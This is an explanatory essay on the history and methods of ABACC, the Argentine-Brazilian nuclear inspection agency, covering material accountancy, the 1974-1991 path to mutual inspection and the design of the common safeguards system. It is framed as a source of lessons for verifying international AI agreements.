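# ABACC, the Argentine–Brazilian nuclear inspection agency, and what it suggests for verifying AI agreements

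## How nuclear material is counted, and where Argentina and Brazil stood around 1980

The Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) sends engineers from each country to inspect the other's nuclear facilities. The two governments created it by a treaty signed at Guadalajara, Mexico, on 18 July 1991, and its headquarters are in Rio de Janeiro. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap 2022) calls it the world's only bilateral agency for nuclear safeguards, which are measures to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

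ABACC's start-up time, the interval from the signing of its treaty to its first inspection, matters to people planning how states might verify an agreement on artificial intelligence. AI systems change a good deal within a year, so inspectors who arrive five years after a treaty is signed may end up checking things that no longer matter. Planners therefore want to know whether other states could match ABACC's start-up time. ABACC may have started quickly because it had only two members to satisfy, or because those members had been in contact about their nuclear programmes for about a decade before they signed. Judging between these explanations requires some knowledge of what the inspectors do and where the two countries stood when the contacts began.

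### From declaration to conclusion

Most of the terms used in counting nuclear material come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna organisation that inspects nuclear plants worldwide. Its inspectors look for the loss of a definite amount, called the significant quantity. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines this as the approximate amount of a material that might be enough to make one explosive device, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also estimates how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon.

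| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into weapon parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds, 1–3 months from irradiated fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | As for plutonium |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |

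The conversion times determine how often inspectors need to visit. Yearly visits are of little use if a state could turn the material into weapon parts in ten days.

The state first declares each plant's layout, the form and quantity of the material inside, and the route the material takes through the building. The inspectorate uses this declaration to define material balance areas, which are zones where everything that enters, leaves or stays can be measured. The operator keeps a ledger for each area, and the state uses it to prepare its reports. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, lists the reports that Argentina and Brazil send to ABACC. One records changes in stock, for instance every month. Another lists the material physically on hand on a given date, and a third gives the balance over a longer period, such as a year. The first full declaration, called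 the initial inventory, matters more than any later one because every later figure is calculated from it.

Material accountancy means keeping those ledgers and checking them against measurement. Where the material comes as countable items, such as finished fuel assemblies, the books should balance exactly. Powders, liquids and gases are harder. Some of the material sticks in the pipes, every scale and every laboratory analysis has an error, and the IAEA expects the stock in the books to differ from the stock on the floor. The difference has a name and a formula:

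opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

A hypothetical fuel plant starts the year with 400.0 kg of uranium-235, receives 250.0 kg and ships 240.0 kg. When the staff measure what is left, they find 407.6 kg.

400.0 + 250.0 − 240.0 − 407.6 = 2.4

According to the books, the plant should hold 410.0 kg, but 2.4 kg of that is missing. The gap could be theft or measurement error. Suppose the measurement errors in all four terms combine to a standard deviation of 1.5 kg. That is a few tenths of one per cent of the material in the account, about what the IAEA expects of uranium plants. The inspectors assume that the true loss is zero and check whether 2.4 kg falls outside the range that error alone would produce. They usually set that range at two or three standard deviations either side of zero, which here is 3.0 or 4.5 kg. The missing 2.4 kg is 1.6 standard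 deviations, inside both limits. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a plant that had lost nothing would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about 11 years out of 100, so an inspectorate that raised the alarm at 2.4 kg would often accuse honest operators.

So the figure is no sign of diversion, but it doesn't rule diversion out. A thief who took 2.4 kg a year would stay within the limits every year and have 24 kg after ten, so the IAEA also adds up the differences over successive periods. If the errors are random and independent from year to year, the standard deviation of a ten-year total is 1.5 × √10, or about 4.7 kg, and 24 kg is about five standard deviations from zero. But if the error is a constant bias in one of the scales, it accumulates as fast as the theft does, and the ten-year total is no more informative than a single year's figure.

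The problem is worse at larger plants. For a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel, the IAEA puts the expected uncertainty of a balance at 1 per cent. If the plant had 800 kg of plutonium in its account, the standard deviation of the balance would be 8 kg, which is one significant quantity.

Seals and cameras fill some of the gaps in accountancy. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit, and a camera records movements while the inspectors are away. Both let inspectors rely on an earlier measurement instead of repeating it. If a seal is broken, the inspectors must measure the material again, although the break does not prove that any is missing.

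Then come the inspections themselves. ABACC's inspectors audit documents, count and identify items, measure material without destroying it, check seals and cameras, and take samples for a laboratory. They need not measure everything. For a group of N similar items, the IAEA calculates the number to check as

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where β is the chance of missing a diversion that the inspectorate will tolerate, and D is the number of items that a thief would have to empty to collect the amount in question. Suppose that a store holds 200 drums, each with 5 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched form. A significant quantity is 75 kg, so the thief must empty 15 drums. For a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one empty drum (β = 0.1), the inspectors must check 29 of the 200, provided that they choose at random and that their instruments recognise an empty drum. Had the thief needed only one drum,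 they would have had to check 180.

In the last step, ABACC assesses the inspectors' report and sends the result to the national authority, which controls nuclear material in the country concerned. The IAEA also reports after each inspection, usually within 60 days, and reviews its conclusions for each state every year. These accounts cover only declared material, so they can balance even if a government has built a secret plant.

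### Enrichment and the two treaties

An enrichment plant is among the most worrying plants that a government might leave out. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If none are lost, enriching to 4 per cent, the level for a typical power reactor, leaves those 7 atoms among 175. At 20 per cent they are among 35, and at 90 per cent, a typical level for weapons, among about 8. A plant that has made ordinary reactor fuel has therefore already removed some 825 of the 992 atoms that must be removed to reach 90 per cent, and the same machines can remove the rest. Brazil and the inspectors would later argue over how to measure such a plant without learning its secrets. The other route to a weapon uses plutonium, which forms in the uranium fuel of a working reactor and which a reprocessing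 plant can then extract.

Two treaties already addressed these dangers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect on 5 March 1970. Members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, and they promise not to pass such weapons on and to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". Under Article III, they also accept safeguards on nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities" on their territory or under their control. These are called comprehensive safeguards. They partly address the problem of undeclared plants, because failing to declare one is itself a breach.

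The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in February 1967, covers Latin America and the Caribbean and makes no such division among the region's countries. Under Article 1, each party undertakes to use its nuclear material and facilities exclusively for peaceful purposes and to take no part in testing, making or possessing nuclear weapons. Each must also conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. A separate article covers explosions for peaceful purposes, and *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (Goldemberg, Feu Alvim and Mafra, 2018) says the treaty still permitted them. This was a serious gap, because a nuclear explosive built to dig a canal could also be used to destroy a city.

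Neither treaty was in force for Argentina or Brazil in 1980. Both countries stayed outside the NPT until the 1990s. Accounts differ on why Tlatelolco was not in force. Dunlap writes that neither country ratified it after their relations soured over rival dams on the Paraná River. According to Goldemberg and colleagues, Argentina had not ratified it, while Brazil had ratified it but declined to waive Article 28, which let a signatory delay the treaty's entry into force for itself until outside powers had signed the protocols. The second account is more specific and probably more reliable.

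### Two programmes, mostly out of sight

Argentina had built its programme around reactors that run on natural uranium. These reactors need heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, but they don't need enriched fuel, which a foreign supplier could withhold. Atucha I, built in cooperation with West Germany, was already operating, and a second station, of the Canadian CANDU type, was under construction at Embalse. The National Atomic Energy Commission ran the programme under a military government and planned to do much more than generate electricity. Goldemberg and colleagues report that the commission had produced plutonium on a laboratory scale and was building a reprocessing plant. It was also working secretly on a plant at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia, which was to enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion, forcing uranium gas through porous barriers.

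Brazil had taken the opposite course. In the late 1960s it bought a complete power station, Angra I, from the American company Westinghouse. The reactor ran on low-enriched uranium, which Brazil could not make. Military men and scientists complained, and held up Argentina as the better example. In June 1975 the government of General Ernesto Geisel responded by signing an agreement with West Germany for eight reactors of 1,300 megawatts each by 1990, at a cost of $10 billion, together with plants for enrichment and reprocessing. The official reason was the oil crisis of 1973. Goldemberg and colleagues point out that this made little sense in a country that drew its electricity mainly from dams and burned its oil in vehicles and factories.

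The agreement did not deliver independence either. The United States vetoed the sale of centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and the Germans offered an untested "jet-nozzle" process instead. The Carter administration then cancelled the guarantee of American fuel for Angra I. After that, the three armed services each started their own programme. The navy worked on centrifuges, officially to power a submarine. The army planned a graphite reactor that would have been well suited to producing plutonium but a costly way to generate electricity. The air force tried enrichment by laser. Goldemberg and colleagues date the navy's first uranium enriched to 20 per cent to "1979 or 1980", which looks too early, since by their own account these programmes started only around 1979.

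Safeguards in both countries applied only to particular plants and supplies. A foreign seller would insist on them for the reactor it supplied, and the IAEA would inspect that reactor and its fuel. Agreements of this type have since become rare. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* names only India, Israel and Pakistan as states where the IAEA still worked under them. In Argentina and Brazil, they did not cover the plants that mattered most, which the two countries were building for themselves. An inspector could close the material balance at Angra I and learn nothing about the Brazilian navy's centrifuges. Neither country had ever given an outsider an initial inventory of all its nuclear material.

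Geisel told Brazil's National Security Council that the government had no intention of building a bomb, but that "we should leave the option open according to the circumstances". A secret Brazilian document of November 1984 listed nuclear explosives, for "peaceful purposes", among the aims of the military programmes. Goldemberg and colleagues nonetheless conclude that there is no historical evidence of an actual weapons programme in Argentina or Brazil, only of secret work on technologies that would have made one possible later. They are not detached observers, since Goldemberg argued against nuclear weapons in the Brazilian debate of 1991, but the documents they cite fit their conclusion. They are also right that the secret work broke no agreement that applied to either state at the time.

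Neither neighbour had the means to reach such a calm view at the time. Brazil had no right to inspect anything in Argentina, so it relied on its spies. In August 1981 a study for Brazil's National Security Council warned that Argentina could make a nuclear device sooner than Brazil could. A year later Brazilian intelligence agents in Buenos Aires called Argentina the strongest candidate in the Third World to join the nuclear powers, but concluded that it was not building a bomb.

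The two governments agreed that the NPT was discriminatory. It required them to give up nuclear weapons permanently while five other states kept theirs, and to open all their nuclear plants to inspectors while those five opened only the ones they chose. Nationalists in many developing countries called this a "new colonialism". The two governments objected to the unequal terms, but not to every kind of inspection. In its agreement with West Germany, Brazil had accepted safeguards on all the equipment, material and information it received, a regime that Goldemberg and colleagues describe as very invasive and without precedent in any other country.

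## From rivalry to mutual visits, 1974–1989

Argentina and Brazil did not object to inspection as such, so they could have agreed to inspect each other. A West German diplomat and an American congressman each suggested this in the 1970s, and an Argentine president proposed two more versions in the 1980s. Brazil rejected or put off all four. The treaty that created ABACC came seventeen years after the first proposal, so the delay was not due to a lack of ideas.

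### Four proposals

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it called peaceful, and countries that sold nuclear equipment began to worry about customers outside the NPT. West Germany was then negotiating with one such customer, Brazil, and the two reached an agreement in 1975. *"A verification cotton" between crystals* (2025), a journal article based on archives in Argentina, Brazil and Germany, traces the first inspection proposal to these talks. By July 1974 the West German negotiators, led by Ambassador Werner Ungerer, had sketched a regional inspectorate called SUDATOM, modelled on Euratom, which inspects nuclear plants in the European Community. Brazil and Argentina would join first and their neighbours later. A local inspectorate would cost less and make it easier for West Germany to sell sensitive technology to a country that refused to sign the NPT.

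The Brazilians did not like the SUDATOM proposal, and Argentina, the other intended founder, was not part of the negotiation. In 1976 Brazil and West Germany agreed to IAEA safeguards for their whole joint programme. That probably ended SUDATOM, since West Germany, as the seller, now had its guarantee and nobody else had asked for a regional body.

Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, took a simpler plan to Buenos Aires and Brasília in August 1977. Each country would renounce nuclear explosives and let the other monitor its facilities on site, and neither would have to sign the NPT or join Tlatelolco. The Brazilian foreign ministry rejected the plan at once, according to *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015), the transcript of a conference at which retired officials from both countries compared their memories with declassified documents.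 The Argentines liked it because they thought mutual inspection might reassure Canada, which was supplying their second nuclear power station and had toughened its terms after the Indian test. The Carter administration was sceptical, but American diplomats later became keen supporters, once they saw that pressure was achieving little and the CIA had begun to report that neither country was building a bomb.

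In the following years Argentine officials kept raising mutual inspection with Brazil, though it is unclear how much Findley influenced them. In September 1976 Carlos Castro Madero, the naval officer who ran Argentina's atomic energy commission, had already proposed a joint declaration about the two countries' nuclear intentions, and Brazil had turned that down too.

Brazil made one approach of its own. In 1984 Roberto Abdenur, a diplomat on the foreign minister's staff, suggested that the two countries jointly renounce peaceful nuclear explosions. He stressed that he was speaking only for himself. Argentina accepted, but the Brazilian foreign ministry then found that nobody else in Brasília would support the idea and had to withdraw it.

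The same thing happened to Raúl Alfonsín, the civilian who became Argentina's president in December 1983. In May 1985 his foreign minister, Dante Caputo, offered Brazil a system of bilateral control with its own standards, independent of the IAEA but credible to it. His Brazilian counterpart replied that the matter was sensitive and he would have to consult at home. Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, a diplomat who then worked for Brazil's National Security Council, recalled that six ministries, agencies and companies were competing for control of nuclear policy, and that people feared one of them would use mutual safeguards to weaken another. Rex Nazaré, who headed Brazil's nuclear commission, wanted to settle first who was in charge. Brazil declined the system and agreed to a working group instead.

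In 1986 Alfonsín's government revived the name SUDATOM for a body open to other Latin American states. Former military ministers in Brazil had been saying publicly that their country would have a bomb by 1990. The Argentines hoped that inspections would prevent this and let both countries drop their reservations about Tlatelolco. They left open whether inspectors would visit regularly or occasionally. José Sarney, Brazil's first civilian president since 1964, could not impose inspections on his armed forces and left the issue to his successor.

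Only Argentina and Brazil had to agree to these proposals, but that did not speed them up. Argentina favoured three of the four, and Brazil's refusal was enough to block each of those.

### The dam and the war

Until 1979 the main obstacle to nuclear cooperation was a dispute over the Itaipu dam on the Paraná River. In 1974 Castro Neves, then a junior diplomat in Buenos Aires, visited the Atucha power station with a list of questions from Brazilian technicians. He asked how long the uranium stayed in the reactor and how often the staff replaced it, because fuel removed early contains plutonium better suited to weapons. After five or six questions the director, Jorge Cosentino, told him not to worry, because Argentina was not building the bomb. Cosentino also argued that cooperation would answer foreign accusations against both countries. The Brazilian foreign minister passed these arguments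 on in a memorandum to President Geisel, who wrote on it that cooperation would have to wait until the two countries had resolved their pending issues, including Itaipu.

Brazil and Paraguay were building the Itaipu dam on the Paraná River, a few kilometres upstream of Argentina. Brazil expected the dam to supply about 30 per cent of its energy. Argentina wanted to build another dam with Paraguay at Corpus, downstream of Itaipu, but if Corpus held the water too high, it would flood Itaipu's turbine chambers. Some Argentines also feared that Brazil could open Itaipu's gates and flood the plains below, a weapon they called the "water bomb". Towards the end, the negotiators were arguing over 50 centimetres of water, which Castro Neves recalled was also the margin of error in their measurements.

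The three governments settled the matter on 19 October 1979 with an agreement that fixed the water levels and let both dams go ahead. Seven months later, on 17 May 1980, Argentina and Brazil signed their first nuclear cooperation agreement. Brazil's president, General João Figueiredo, went to Argentina for the signing, the first visit by a Brazilian head of state since 1935. The two sides could move this quickly because Brazilian officials had already drafted a nuclear agreement three times between 1967 and 1979, and Argentine officials once, though none of the drafts had been signed.

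The 1980 agreement covered trade and research, not inspection. Roberto Ornstein, who ran international relations at the Argentine commission, described the results at the 2012 conference. Argentina lent Brazil uranium, and Brazil returned it with extra uranium as interest. A Brazilian factory made the base of the pressure vessel for Argentina's third power station, after the Argentines persuaded Siemens to allow it. Two other deals failed. An Argentine method for concentrating uranium did not suit Brazilian ore, and the company that ran Angra I refused to test Argentine fuel tubes because nobody had consulted it. Ornstein also said at the conference that the agreements had never produced anything concrete, but the pressure vessel seems to contradict this.

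In April 1982, Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, which it calls the Malvinas, and Britain sent a fleet to take them back. Brazil stayed officially neutral but helped Argentina in small ways. It made refuelling difficult for British warships, grounded British bombers that landed on its territory, and represented Argentina in London after Argentina and Britain broke off relations. Rubens Ricupero, who headed the Americas department of the Brazilian foreign ministry, thought the war did a lot to reduce old suspicions, particularly among the military. Britain had used nuclear-powered submarines, and afterwards, according to *"A verification cotton" between crystals*, Argentina and Brazil rewrote their military doctrines around threats from outside the continent.

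Some Brazilian officers still saw Argentina as a threat. In the first year of Sarney's government, the army minister, General Leônidas Pires Gonçalves, invited the foreign minister to a meeting about cooperation with Argentina. Sebastião do Rego Barros, a diplomat who went along, recalled in 2012 that the officers talked instead about the danger from Argentina. They said that Brazil's ammunition would last five hours in a war and that the army would retreat as far as Curitiba before it made a stand. Ornstein replied to Rego Barros that the Argentines had expected the Brazilians to walk to Buenos Aires.

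Defeat in the Falklands brought down the Argentine military government, and Alfonsín moved quickly to take control of nuclear policy. A commission questioned the atomic energy commission's staff for about three months and concluded that they had not been working on a weapon. Alfonsín also set up a foreign ministry department to run nuclear diplomacy, which the atomic energy commission had until then handled largely by itself. In Brazil the generals gave up power on their own terms. Congress chose Tancredo Neves as president in 1985, but he died before taking office. The post went to his running mate, Sarney, who had close ties to the military and no mandate of his own.

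### Letters, envoys and visits

By this time each government had started to tell the other its secrets shortly before making them public. On 18 November 1983 Argentina's outgoing military government announced that it had enriched uranium at Pilcaniyeu. Its president had already written to Figueiredo, so Brazil heard before the United States did. The news still came as a surprise. Even Ornstein, a childhood friend of Castro Madero who had worked at the commission for years, had not known that the plant was being built. A diplomat at the Brazilian embassy in Buenos Aires looked into the electricity supply around Pilcaniyeu and reported that it could not power enough compressors for enrichment on a significant scale.

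Alfonsín and Sarney met at Foz do Iguaçu, on the border, in November 1985. About a month earlier, Brazilian military aircraft had twice left their routes to fly over Pilcaniyeu. When Alfonsín landed, he offered to visit the Itaipu dam immediately, and the two presidents went together. On 30 November they signed a joint declaration on nuclear policy, which committed both countries to using nuclear energy peacefully and created the working group. The foreign ministries led it, and the nuclear commissions and companies sent members. The group proposed exchanges of information and visits by technicians and politicians, and the presidents adopted these ideas in further declarations over the next three years. In April 1988 they made the group a permanent committee.

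In July 1987, twenty months after Foz do Iguaçu, Sarney toured Pilcaniyeu with a party from the Brazilian nuclear commission. It was the first presidential visit to a secret plant. Later that year, before Brazil announced that it too could enrich uranium, Sarney sent Ricupero to tell Alfonsín. Ricupero thought the news helped, because Brazil's nuclear officials had been reluctant to go further while Argentina was ahead. Now, he said, "it was as if we had tied the game". Alfonsín visited the Brazilian enrichment plant at Iperó in April 1988, and Sarney saw the Argentine reprocessing plant at Ezeiza that November. One chapter by Mallea and colleagues places Alfonsín's visit at Resende in 1986, probably by mistake, since their introduction gives Iperó and 1988. The same chapter says that Sarney received him against the advice of Nazaré, who feared that one visit would lead to demands for more.

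Visitors who walk through an enrichment plant with their own technicians can see that it exists, which process it uses and roughly how large it is. This information was useful because both governments had built their enrichment plants in secret. Brazilian technicians had earlier visited the reprocessing plant at Ezeiza, which Argentina announced in 1978, and Castro Neves recalled that its size persuaded them it was no danger. They had a better reason for confidence in that the plant had very little fuel to reprocess. The used fuel from Argentina's power stations was under IAEA safeguards, and Argentina needed permission from West Germany or Canada to reprocess it.

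But a tour can't show how much uranium has passed through a plant or where it went. Inspectors need accounts of the material for that, and the two countries had not yet exchanged even an initial inventory. Visitors also see only what the host chooses to show them, and they can't find a plant the host hasn't mentioned. Before 1983, satellite photographs made the Americans suspicious of Pilcaniyeu, and the nuclear attaché at their embassy tried to visit the site. Ornstein said that the Argentines camouflaged everything and showed the attaché around, and that he left without speaking to anyone. The attaché lost his job because of the mistake.

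Brazil's shafts at Cachimbo show how far the two governments relied on each other's word. In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* reported that the Brazilian air force had drilled two deep shafts in northern Brazil for nuclear tests. Brazil gave Argentina an informal note saying the shafts were for nuclear waste. Adolfo Saracho, who then ran nuclear affairs at the Argentine foreign ministry, said relations were very good at the time and his side asked for nothing more. The explanation was probably false, since *"A verification cotton" between crystals* describes Cachimbo as an intended test site, and Sarney's successor made a public show of closing it in 1990.

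### Was there a nuclear rivalry to end?

Historians disagree about how dangerous all this was. In older accounts, such as Charles Kupchan's, each government in the late 1970s feared the other's nuclear plans, and cooperation prevented an arms race. These accounts describe a security dilemma, in which one state's precautions look like a threat to its neighbour, which then takes precautions of its own. Matias Spektor, Nicholas Wheeler and Dani Nedal reject this reading in their chapter of the conference book. They accept that the two countries were political rivals whose armed forces planned for war with each other, but argue that neither was close to enriching uranium on an industrial scale and that both resented the American rules more than they feared each other. Mallea, in *Claves históricas de la identidad nuclear argentino-brasileña*, goes further and argues that the rivalry never extended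 to the nuclear field.

Much of the evidence for this view comes from one meeting in Rio de Janeiro on 21–23 March 2012. The organisers used a method called critical oral history, which brings former officials together with scholars and documents from the period. They searched archives, interviewed the participants individually, and gave each a volume of about 200 pages to read. They left out the most senior figures because the others might have deferred to them. During the sessions, the researchers sent messages to Spektor, who was chairing, so that he could challenge answers immediately.

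The method's worst limit, which Mallea and colleagues acknowledge, is that their witnesses kept suggesting that cooperation had gone smoothly when the documents showed that it had not. The witnesses had a motive, because both governments use the success of their cooperation to resist more intrusive inspection from outside. Four Brazilians and three Argentines took part. Six were diplomats and the seventh was Ornstein, a retired naval captain, so the group included no working scientist and none of the Brazilian officers who had wanted a bomb. The publications that followed are not independent of one another either, since *The origins of nuclear cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor, 2015) draws on the same three days, and Mallea, an Argentine diplomat, co-edited the transcript.

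The witnesses also contradicted each other. Luiz Felipe Lampreia, a former Brazilian foreign minister, called the 1978 announcement about Ezeiza perhaps the moment of greatest anxiety between the two countries. Oscar Camilión, then Argentina's ambassador in Brasília, had never heard a Brazilian official mention it. Lampreia explained that nobody would have shared such a worry with the Argentine ambassador. Memories of Cachimbo differ too. At a 1996 workshop, nobody disputed that the shafts had seriously worried officials and scientists on both sides, but in 2012 Ornstein remembered only "some bewilderment".

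The documents and testimony support a narrow version of the newer view, that neither government set out to build a bomb because of the other. Mallea's wider claim is hard to accept. Brazil's nuclear establishment redoubled its work on enrichment after the news from Pilcaniyeu, and its air force flew over the plant. In September 1985 General Leônidas claimed in public that Argentina could test a bomb at any moment, and asked for more money for Brazil's programme. His colleagues thought he was mostly after the money, but the claim could help him get it only if people found the threat believable. Spektor, Wheeler and Nedal also admit that they can't say how Brazil would have reacted to a plant that could enrich uranium on an industrial scale. The two governments may have stayed calm only because both programmes were small.

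### Why they cooperated

Mallea puts the most weight on outside pressure. After the Indian test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control sales. In 1978 the United States passed a law requiring its customers to accept comprehensive safeguards, which put at risk the fuel for Argentina's research reactors and for Angra I. Ornstein recalled that Castro Madero expected the pressure to grow and thought the only defence was to work with Brazil to convince the world that neither country had a military programme. This accounts well for the timing of the 1980 agreement and for why two military governments wanted it. But the same pressure also produced the secret plants, which would themselves need inspecting, years before it led to any inspections. Argentina started work at Pilcaniyeu because the Americans had refused it enriched uranium. Washington later supported, and sometimes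 paid for, joint training of Argentine and Brazilian specialists in nuclear accounting.

Sara Kutchesfahani, a political scientist, stresses the role of the scientists, who had got to know each other across the border while their governments were quarrelling. Brazilian officials attended the opening of Argentina's Ezeiza research centre in December 1967, and a draft agreement was circulating in Buenos Aires the next year. Castro Madero and his Brazilian counterpart already knew each other from meetings at the IAEA. These friendships help to explain why the two sides could agree so soon after the dam settlement, but not why cooperation began when it did, because the contacts were twelve years old by then and Geisel had overruled the scientists. Not all the experts wanted inspection, and Nazaré, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, resisted it more than once.

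Etel Solingen and others have argued that the breakthroughs came with elected government. The 1980 agreement counts against this, since two generals signed it. But civilian presidents opened the secret plants, and it is hard to imagine the officers who had hidden them doing the same. Civilian rule helped more in Argentina, where a discredited army could not block Alfonsín. In Brazil, the change of government left Sarney dependent on the army and divided the nuclear agencies, and both slowed inspection.

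Wheeler, who planned the conference as part of a study of trust between nuclear rivals, believes that trust between Presidents Alfonsín and Sarney kept the process going through its awkward moments. Ricupero called Sarney's friendship sincere. Mallea and Spektor write in their introduction that the two men were not particularly friendly and had no common language, but that their meetings created a strong bond. Both also had their own reasons to cooperate, since Alfonsín wanted to restore Argentina's standing after the war and Sarney wanted to look like a statesman at home, where he was weak. Their relationship got them into each other's plants but did not produce an inspectorate. Alfonsín left office in 1989, and when Sarney left in 1990, five years after Caputo's proposal, neither country yet had a right to inspect anything in the other.

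## Designing the common system and the treaty, 1990–1991

In September 1990 Fernando Collor, Brazil's new president, went to the base at Cachimbo and threw a spadeful of lime onto the intended nuclear test site. People used to spread lime over corpses to hide the smell, and *"A verification cotton" between crystals* interprets the gesture as a burial of Brazil's interest in nuclear explosives. Collor was in a stronger political position than Sarney to do this because he had won a direct election, the first in Brazil for over two decades. He closed down the armed forces' secret nuclear work apart from the navy's submarine project, which he put under civilian supervision. In Argentina, Carlos Menem had succeeded Alfonsín in 1989 and wanted to continue his policy towards Brazil. Brazilian governments had turned down or put off every earlier plan for mutual inspection, so Collor's arrival removed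 the main obstacle.

The lime could not reassure sceptical Argentines for long, because the Brazilian air force could drill another shaft somewhere else. Ordinary nuclear inspections would not have detected the drilling, because inspectors count uranium and plutonium, and a test shaft contains neither until someone lowers a bomb into it. Each country needed to know what the other was doing with its uranium.

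Presidents Collor and Menem issued a joint communiqué in Buenos Aires on 6 July 1990. That month, their governments asked specialists from both countries to draft a Common System for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (SCCC, from its initials in Spanish and Portuguese). According to ABACC's chronology, the presidents approved the system in a declaration on nuclear policy that they signed at Foz do Iguaçu on 28 November. The declaration also led the two countries to begin inspecting each other, open talks with the IAEA and start work on bringing the Treaty of Tlatelolco fully into force, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

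Marco Marzo, a Brazilian safeguards specialist who helped draft the system and later worked at ABACC, said in a 2015 interview that the presidents had met in December. He probably misremembered. *ABACC*, a talk he gave in Israel in the mid-1990s, puts the meeting in November, and the 1991 treaty cites the declaration by its exact date.

### One set of rules for two countries

The specialists met five or six times in 1990, alternating between Brazil and Argentina. Marzo recalled that their assignment seemed "very mysterious", since nobody had told them what the governments meant to do with a common system. They took a common system to mean that any company or laboratory that handled nuclear material should have the same duties and rights on either side of the border. Achieving this was difficult because each country had its own regulations.

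They still had a system ready for the presidents in less than five months. It helped that they had already met on training courses, as Marzo said in 2015. It also helped that they based their first version on the IAEA's older model for safeguards on particular plants and supplies, which operators in both countries knew from the inspections that foreign sellers had demanded. Inventing their own methods of counting nuclear material would have taken far longer.

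Because of the choice of model, the specialists had to rewrite the whole system when the governments later decided to bring in the IAEA, so that it would fit the IAEA's model for comprehensive safeguards. The plants also had to change their records and reports. The rewrite may be why *"A verification cotton" between crystals* gives the drafting time as a year.

The principles are in an annex to the treaty, and the English translation in the United Nations Treaty Series (1992) calls the scheme the "Joint System". Under the annex, control begins when a plant produces, or a company imports, nuclear material pure enough to go straight into fuel manufacture or enrichment. Ore does not qualify, and neither does ordinary yellowcake, the concentrate that mills make from ore. A Brazilian mining company could therefore stockpile yellowcake without entering it in ABACC's records. The yellowcake would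 be of little use for a weapon until someone purified it, and control would begin at the plant that did so. If that plant was secret, the inspectors would have to find it by other means. Marzo said that the IAEA uses exactly the same starting point.

Control ends when the material leaves both countries, goes into a use that has no bearing on weapons (such as ceramic glazes), or becomes so diluted or altered that nobody could practically recover it. Without this rule, the ledgers would fill with traces of uranium in waste drums, and inspectors would spend their time on them.

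Between those two points, the amount of inspection depends on the plant. The annex lists six things to consider:

- the type of material, judged by its isotopes
- the time needed to convert it into weapon parts
- how much the plant holds or processes
- the type of plant
- its importance compared with the country's other plants
- whether seals and cameras can be used there

These can conflict. A laboratory with 200 grams of plutonium has material that could become weapon parts within weeks, but 200 grams is only a fortieth of a significant quantity. A store with 40 tonnes of natural uranium holds four significant quantities, but turning them into weapon parts would take months and require enrichment or a reactor. The annex gives no formula for weighing the six against each other. The more detailed General Procedures set conditions for the number of inspections a year, and these also depend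 on how well the operator measures its material. Marzo thought this was an improvement on the IAEA's comprehensive agreements, which he believed let the agency decide almost arbitrarily how often to inspect.

The General Procedures have four chapters. The first contains the basic criteria, including the points at which control begins and ends. The second requires a plant to supply information about its design, measure its material and take a physical inventory in order to get a licence. The third gives the duties of the national authority, which inspects the plants itself, notifies ABACC of certain events and sends it reports. The fourth covers ABACC's own work, including visits by each country's inspectors to the other country. According to ABACC, the procedures also regulate transfers of material within a country and across its borders.

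A set of manuals applies the rules to each type of plant, because the checks differ. At a reactor, inspectors can count fuel assemblies, while at an enrichment plant they have to weigh cylinders and measure the enrichment of the uranium inside. The IAEA writes similar documents, but those cover only its own dealings with the plant. The ABACC manuals also specify the plant's obligations to the national authority and the national authority's obligations to ABACC.

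This extra layer is the main difference between ABACC and Euratom. Marzo explained that Euratom deals directly with the operators, and that countries such as Italy and Spain no longer run a national system. Argentina and Brazil kept theirs. A figure from a Brazilian plant goes through the Brazilian commission before it reaches ABACC, which takes longer but lets the commission look for its own mistakes. A dishonest government could also alter the figure at this stage, so ABACC has to check the reports against the nuclear material.

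### Why the two commissions did not simply inspect each other

The specialists drafting the system expected Brazil's nuclear commission to inspect Argentina's plants and Argentina's commission to inspect Brazil's. This would have been cheap and quick, because both commissions already had safeguards staff and neither country would have needed to set up, house or pay for a new organization. The commissions began these inspections before the treaty was signed.

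The presidents announced at Foz do Iguaçu that they wanted a separate organisation to run the system. Marzo said that this surprised the people who had drafted the system. He recalled that, in the discussions of late 1990, the negotiators had realised that any irregularity an inspector found could set off a conflict between the two countries. Irregularities are common in nuclear accounting, even at plants where nobody is cheating. If the Argentine commission had found one in Brazil, an Argentine government agency would have had to accuse a Brazilian one. Brazil's commission, which was inspecting Argentina at the same time, might have been tempted to find something in return.

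A separate agency can ask the first questions about a discrepancy without committing either government. Most discrepancies are probably resolved at that stage, for example when someone finds a missing receipt. The agency does less to calm a real dispute, since both governments still hear about a serious discrepancy and have to decide what to do.

The second reason concerned the IAEA. José Luiz Carvalho, who ran Brazil's nuclear commission under Collor, called the arrangement a "nuclear cotton". The image came from Bernadino Campos, a former Brazilian naval officer and safeguards expert. A layer of cotton keeps two hard but fragile crystals from damaging each other. In Carvalho's version, one crystal was the two countries and the other was the IAEA.

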